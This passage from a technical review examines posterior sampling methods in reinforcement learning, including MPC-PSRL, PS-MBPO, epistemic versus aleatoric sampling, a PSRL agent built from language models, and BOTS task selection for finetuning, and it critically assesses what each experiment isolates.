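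For models that are linear in d state and action variables, Fan and Ming also proved a Bayesian regret bound of order d√(H³T) over T steps in episodes of length H. Earlier bounds for PSRL with continuous states either grew exponentially with H or left the dependence on H unclear. Their proof uses the noise in the transitions. If two models predict slightly different means for the next state, the noise makes their next-state distributions overlap almost completely, so the expected values can differ only slightly. The constant in this step depends on the variance of the noise. For normal noise it is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so the bound becomes useless as the environment approaches determinism.

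The experiments used four tasks, with five trials each:

- Cartpole, a pole balanced on a cart, and Pendulum, in versions with and without random noise in the transitions and rewards.
- Reacher and Pusher, two tasks with a seven-jointed robot arm.

Fan and Ming compared MPC-PSRL with two ensemble methods, PETS and MBPO, and two model-free methods, SAC and DDPG. On the noisy versions of Cartpole and Pendulum, MPC-PSRL clearly beat the other model-based methods. On the deterministic versions, with the true reward function given, they found no significant difference between the model-based methods. On Pusher and Reacher, again with true rewards, MPC-PSRL learned faster than PETS and MBPO. Its final performance was similar to theirs on Pusher and higher on Reacher. When the agent also had to learn the rewards, MPC-PSRL learned faster than the baselines that could handle this setting and matched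 SAC's final performance.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of sampling. MPC-PSRL uses the same kind of planner as PETS, but it has a Bayesian last layer instead of an ensemble, and it draws one model per episode instead of averaging rewards over the networks. Fan and Ming credit both the better estimate of uncertainty and the sampling. Planning on the mean of the same posterior would have separated the two effects, but they report no such run.

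### When the exact recipe is wrong

MPC-PSRL draws a model from an approximate posterior and follows the policy that is optimal for that model, as exact posterior sampling does with the true posterior. Wang, Chen and Murphy (2024) show in *Model-based Policy Optimization under Approximate Bayesian Inference* that this can be a mistake. Their small example has two hypotheses with true posterior probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and each hypothesis has its own best policy. Exact posterior sampling therefore follows the first hypothesis's best policy two thirds of the time.

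Now suppose the approximate posterior wrongly gives hypothesis 2 a probability of 1. An agent that draws a model and optimises for it will always follow policy 2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between always following policy 2 and the correct distribution over policies is ln 3, the largest possible for any choice of policies. If the agent instead followed policy 1 two thirds of the time after drawing hypothesis 2, it would match the correct distribution exactly. So when the posterior over models is wrong, staying uncertain about the policy even after drawing a model can help.

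The agent can't compute this correction because it requires the true posterior. Wang and colleagues instead let the policy depend on the real data as well as the drawn model. They train each policy on a mixture in which each data point is real with probability λ and otherwise simulated by the model. This is the exact recipe when λ = 0, and the model isn't used when λ = 1.

They prove that the best λ never gives a larger divergence than the exact recipe. This follows immediately because the exact recipe is the case λ = 0, and the proof doesn't show which λ to use. The experiment is more informative. On a task where a cart must swing up a pole and gets a reward only for success, regret was lowest with λ at about 0.4 or 0.5 and highest with λ = 0.

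The full method, PS-MBPO, trains N networks to predict transitions, and it trains M policies for each network. It trains the networks independently, without perturbing the data as ensemble sampling does. At the start of each episode, it picks one of the N × M policies at random. A variant called OPS-MBPO picks policies with high past returns more often and so gradually drops the unpromising ones.

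Wang and colleagues compared PS-MBPO and OPS-MBPO with MBPO, PETS, SAC and another model-based method, SLBO, on seven simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. Four tasks gave a reward at every step, and three gave one only for success. PS-MBPO beat MBPO on all seven. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it reached an average reward of about 3,500 after roughly 40,000 steps, while MBPO took about 150,000. OPS-MBPO was about as good as PS-MBPO on the four tasks with a reward at every step and better on the other three.

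MBPO is close to planning on the average model. It trains a single policy on short simulated runs and picks a network at random for each simulated step, so its simulated data come from the average of the networks. Where PS-MBPO outperforms MBPO, the result is therefore some evidence for posterior sampling, although PS-MBPO also trains more policies.

An ablation tests sampling more directly. It used five transition networks with one, three or five policies for each, and the agent either picked one policy per episode or averaged the action probabilities of all the policies. The networks were of the same kind in both cases. Averaging clearly reduced performance. Adding policies improved the results when the agent sampled but not when it averaged, so the gain did not come from the larger ensemble alone. However, the ablation doesn't test planning on the average model, which could do better than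 averaging policies because it produces one coherent plan. An average of policies can combine incompatible plans, as in the corridor with swapped controls, where the averaged agent presses buttons at random.

### Drawing from the wrong uncertainty

A sampler with an approximate posterior can also err by treating random noise as a lack of knowledge. Charpentier and colleagues measured the effect by comparing their sampling-aleatoric strategy, which makes this error by design, with their sampling-epistemic strategy.

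They tested both strategies with DQN, a method that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action without building a model. They gave DQN four ways of representing uncertainty:

- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network for each prediction.
- An ensemble of independently trained networks.
- Deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of the network's features. This version doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.
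- PostNet, a single network that also estimates how much relevant data it has seen near each state.

The tasks were CartPole, Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed arm) and LunarLander, with five random seeds each. All three versions that separate the two kinds of uncertainty learned significantly faster with epistemic sampling than with aleatoric sampling, which gave low and unstable rewards. On CartPole and LunarLander, epistemic sampling also led to fewer finished episodes, which on these tasks means fewer crashes. The advantage persisted when all agents trained with ε-greedy exploration and differed only in how they chose actions afterwards, in versions of the tasks with added disturbances.

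The quality of the posterior seems to have mattered less. An agent's epistemic uncertainty should shrink as it gathers data, but only PostNet's did. With dropout, the ensemble and deep kernel learning, it rose or failed to settle. PostNet and deep kernel learning recognised states made of pure noise as unfamiliar, but dropout and the ensemble did so poorly. Yet all four earned high rewards with epistemic sampling. On small tasks like these, a posterior with unreliable uncertainty estimates may still be good enough for exploration.

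The comparison shows that the distribution an agent samples from matters. It is weaker evidence about PSRL, because these agents sampled again at every step and had no model to follow for an episode. CartPole and Acrobot also have deterministic dynamics, so most of the "aleatoric" noise the networks predict there must come from other sources, such as changes in the agent's policy during training.

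### Language models as the parts of PSRL

A posterior can also be a piece of text. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) built a version of PSRL from three language models, and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. The designer writes the prior in words. In each episode:

1. One model reads the current description of what the agent knows and doesn't know, and writes down one plausible environment.
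2. A second model chooses actions that would be optimal if that environment were the real one.
3. After the episode, a third model reads what happened and rewrites the description.

None of the prompts includes an instruction to explore. For a problem with a table of states, the description can mention Dirichlet distributions, which leads the third model to keep counts of transitions. For Wordle, a game in which players guess a hidden five-letter word, the description only needs to cover which letters may go where.

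The tasks ranged from fully deterministic to highly random:

| Task | Randomness | Trials | Result for the language-model PSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-armed bandit, 100 pulls | Stochastic rewards | 20 | Nearly greedy in many trials at low temperature, better than standard Thompson sampling at high temperature |
| Customer service, 20 turns | Customer and judge are language models | 20 | Far better than the baselines if the prior included the true solution |
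| RiverSwim, 3 states | Stochastic transitions | 40 | Nearly linear regret with GPT-4o, on par with standard PSRL with o1-mini |
| RiverSwim, 4 states | Stochastic transitions | Not given | Linear regret with o1-mini |
| Combination lock, 8 attempts | Deterministic | 20 | Lowest regret of the agents compared in the main test |
| Wordle, 6 attempts | Deterministic | 40 | Lowest regret of the agents compared |
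| Bandit with an informative arm | Deterministic | 10 | Never learned to use the informative arm |

Each part of the agent was a copy of GPT-4o unless the table lists another model. The baselines on the natural-language tasks were three other language-model agents. Reflexion writes itself advice after each episode. ICRL puts past episodes in the prompt, either all or a random selection. ICPI uses language models to simulate the outcome of each action and picks the best action.

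A written posterior suits both deterministic puzzles. The lock's code has three different digits, so there are 720 possibilities. After entering each digit, the agent learns whether that digit is in the right place, elsewhere in the code or absent. Each observation rules out some codes, and the best policy for a sampled code is to enter it. ICPI never earned a reward on either puzzle and ended up acting at random. Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger DeepSeek-R1 helped every agent on Wordle, but the best baseline with DeepSeek-R1 was still not significantly better than PSRL with GPT-4o.

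The stochastic RiverSwim requires more of the agent, which has to keep counts for every state and action, turn them into probabilities and plan several steps ahead with them. Swimming right succeeds only 35% of the time, and the tempting alternative is a reward of 0.005 at the left end, compared with 1 at the right. Reflexion stopped trying to swim right after a few failed attempts and took the 0.005 reward. ICRL found the best policy in just over a quarter of trials and fell back to the small reward in 60%.

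With GPT-4o, the PSRL agent did better than these but still failed in many trials. The planning model misread probabilities or undervalued distant rewards, and the updating model occasionally dropped a transition from the description, which stopped further learning if that transition was on the way to the large reward. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fixed these failures for three states. The switch hardly affected Reflexion and made ICRL worse.

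Adding one more state brought the failure back. Even for deterministic transitions, the sampled environments kept giving some probability to moves that never happen, often with invented rewards. An exact Dirichlet posterior with pseudo-counts of 0.1 for four states gives an observed transition a probability of 79% after one visit and 97% after ten. The written posterior had the same counts, but the environments sampled from it were slower to concentrate on the observed transitions. The planner also made mistakes even when the sampled environment was accurate. Arumugam and Griffiths expected better models to remove these failures. Both models are now old, so the four-state limit reflects what language models could do at the time and is probably weak evidence about the method.

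The experiments don't isolate how much sampling contributed to the success, because no run used the same written posterior without sampling from it. Sampling probably made no difference on the lock, because every code that remains possible is equally likely. An agent that always entered one of the most probable codes, breaking ties at random, would behave exactly as the sampler does. The lock instead tests how well a language model keeps track of the remaining codes.

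The customer service result has a similar problem. The agent has to find the cause of a customer's complaint by asking questions and suggesting solutions. When GPT-4o wrote the prior, it sometimes left out the true solution, and no baseline did significantly better than PSRL. PSRL's large advantage appeared only when the researchers put the true solution on the list of possibilities, without marking it as correct. That is a fair test of a sampler with a sound prior, but the baselines had no such list.

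The bandit experiment comes closest to a test of sampling, because Arumugam and Griffiths varied the temperature, or randomness, of the language model that draws the hypothesis. At a temperature of zero, the model would write nearly the same hypothesis every time. The best arm gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the other four with 0.4. At temperatures up to 1, the sampled hypothesis often favoured the arm with the most successes so far, so many trials were close to greedy. These trials added little regret within 100 pulls at a temperature of 1, but they expected regret to grow in proportion to time in a longer run. Above 1, the agent behaved more like Thompson sampling, and it had lower regret at 1.2, though they caution against reading much into this difference with only 20 trials. The results still show that a correct written posterior isn't enough, because the counts were mostly right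 at every temperature but the model drew from them too narrowly.

The language-model version also has Thompson sampling's known weakness of trying only actions that could be optimal. Once the agent knows three letters of a Wordle answer, it repeats them in every guess because every remaining word contains them, so it tests only two new letters at a time. Arumugam and Griffiths also built a version of information-directed sampling in which language models estimate the expected regret and information gain of each action. It solved the lock faster by testing new digits in positions it already knew, and on the bandit with an informative arm, it chose that arm at once.

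### Choosing training tasks

Sampling from an approximate posterior is also useful for training language models. In reinforcement finetuning, a model attempts tasks such as maths problems and gets rewards for correct answers. It learns nothing from tasks it always or never solves, because all its attempts get the same reward. It learns most from tasks it solves about half the time, but the trainer doesn't know which these are, and they change as the model improves.

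Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BOTS*, treat this as a bandit problem. Their method keeps a Beta distribution over the model's success rate on each task, draws one rate per task and trains on the tasks whose draws are closest to 0.5. Successes and failures raise the counts, as usual, with two changes:

- Forgetting: at each step, the counts move a fraction λ of the way back to the prior, because old results describe a weaker model.
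- Indirect evidence: a task that the model has not just attempted gets estimated results, with weight ρ. The estimate comes from how a weak and a strong reference model did on the task, and from where the current model stands between them.

With the default λ = ρ = 0.1 and 16 attempts per task, a task's total count rises to 160 above the prior if the trainer selects it at every step, and to 16 above the prior if the trainer never selects it. If the prior counts add up to 2, the draws for a task with a 50% success rate have a standard deviation of about 0.04 in the first case and 0.11 in the second. Because the forgetting of old counts keeps the draws for neglected tasks wide, the trainer never stops returning to them.

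Turning off posterior sampling made the method's choice of tasks less stable, but stability doesn't by itself make the trained model better.

Two other variants give some idea of the effect on learning. One samples but uses only direct results and never forgets them (λ = ρ = 0). The other doesn't sample and relies almost entirely on the latest indirect evidence (λ = ρ = 1). The table shows how many training steps each variant needed to match the best score reached with randomly chosen tasks, as a fraction of the steps that random choice needed. The models are Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

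| Model and subject | Full BOTS | Sampling, direct results only | No sampling, indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, maths | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| 1.5B, code | 0.77 | 1.09 | 0.79 |
| 1.5B, logic | 1.05 | Never | Never |
| 7B, maths | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 7B, code | 1.06 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 7B, logic | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The variant without sampling beat the one that sampled from direct results alone in four of the six cases, and it came close to the full method in three. So the evidence that goes into the posterior seems to matter at least as much as sampling from it. Because the variants also differ in λ and ρ, the table doesn't show how much sampling adds.

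A sweep over λ shows how a posterior of the wrong width affects sampling. On maths with the smaller model, λ = 0.1 gave the 0.72 in the table. With λ = 0, the counts only grew, so the estimates lagged behind the improving model and training never matched the best score from random choice. With λ = 1, the posterior for a task the model had not just attempted was almost as wide as a uniform distribution. Shen and colleagues found that the choice of tasks was then close to random, and training again fell short of the best score from random choice.
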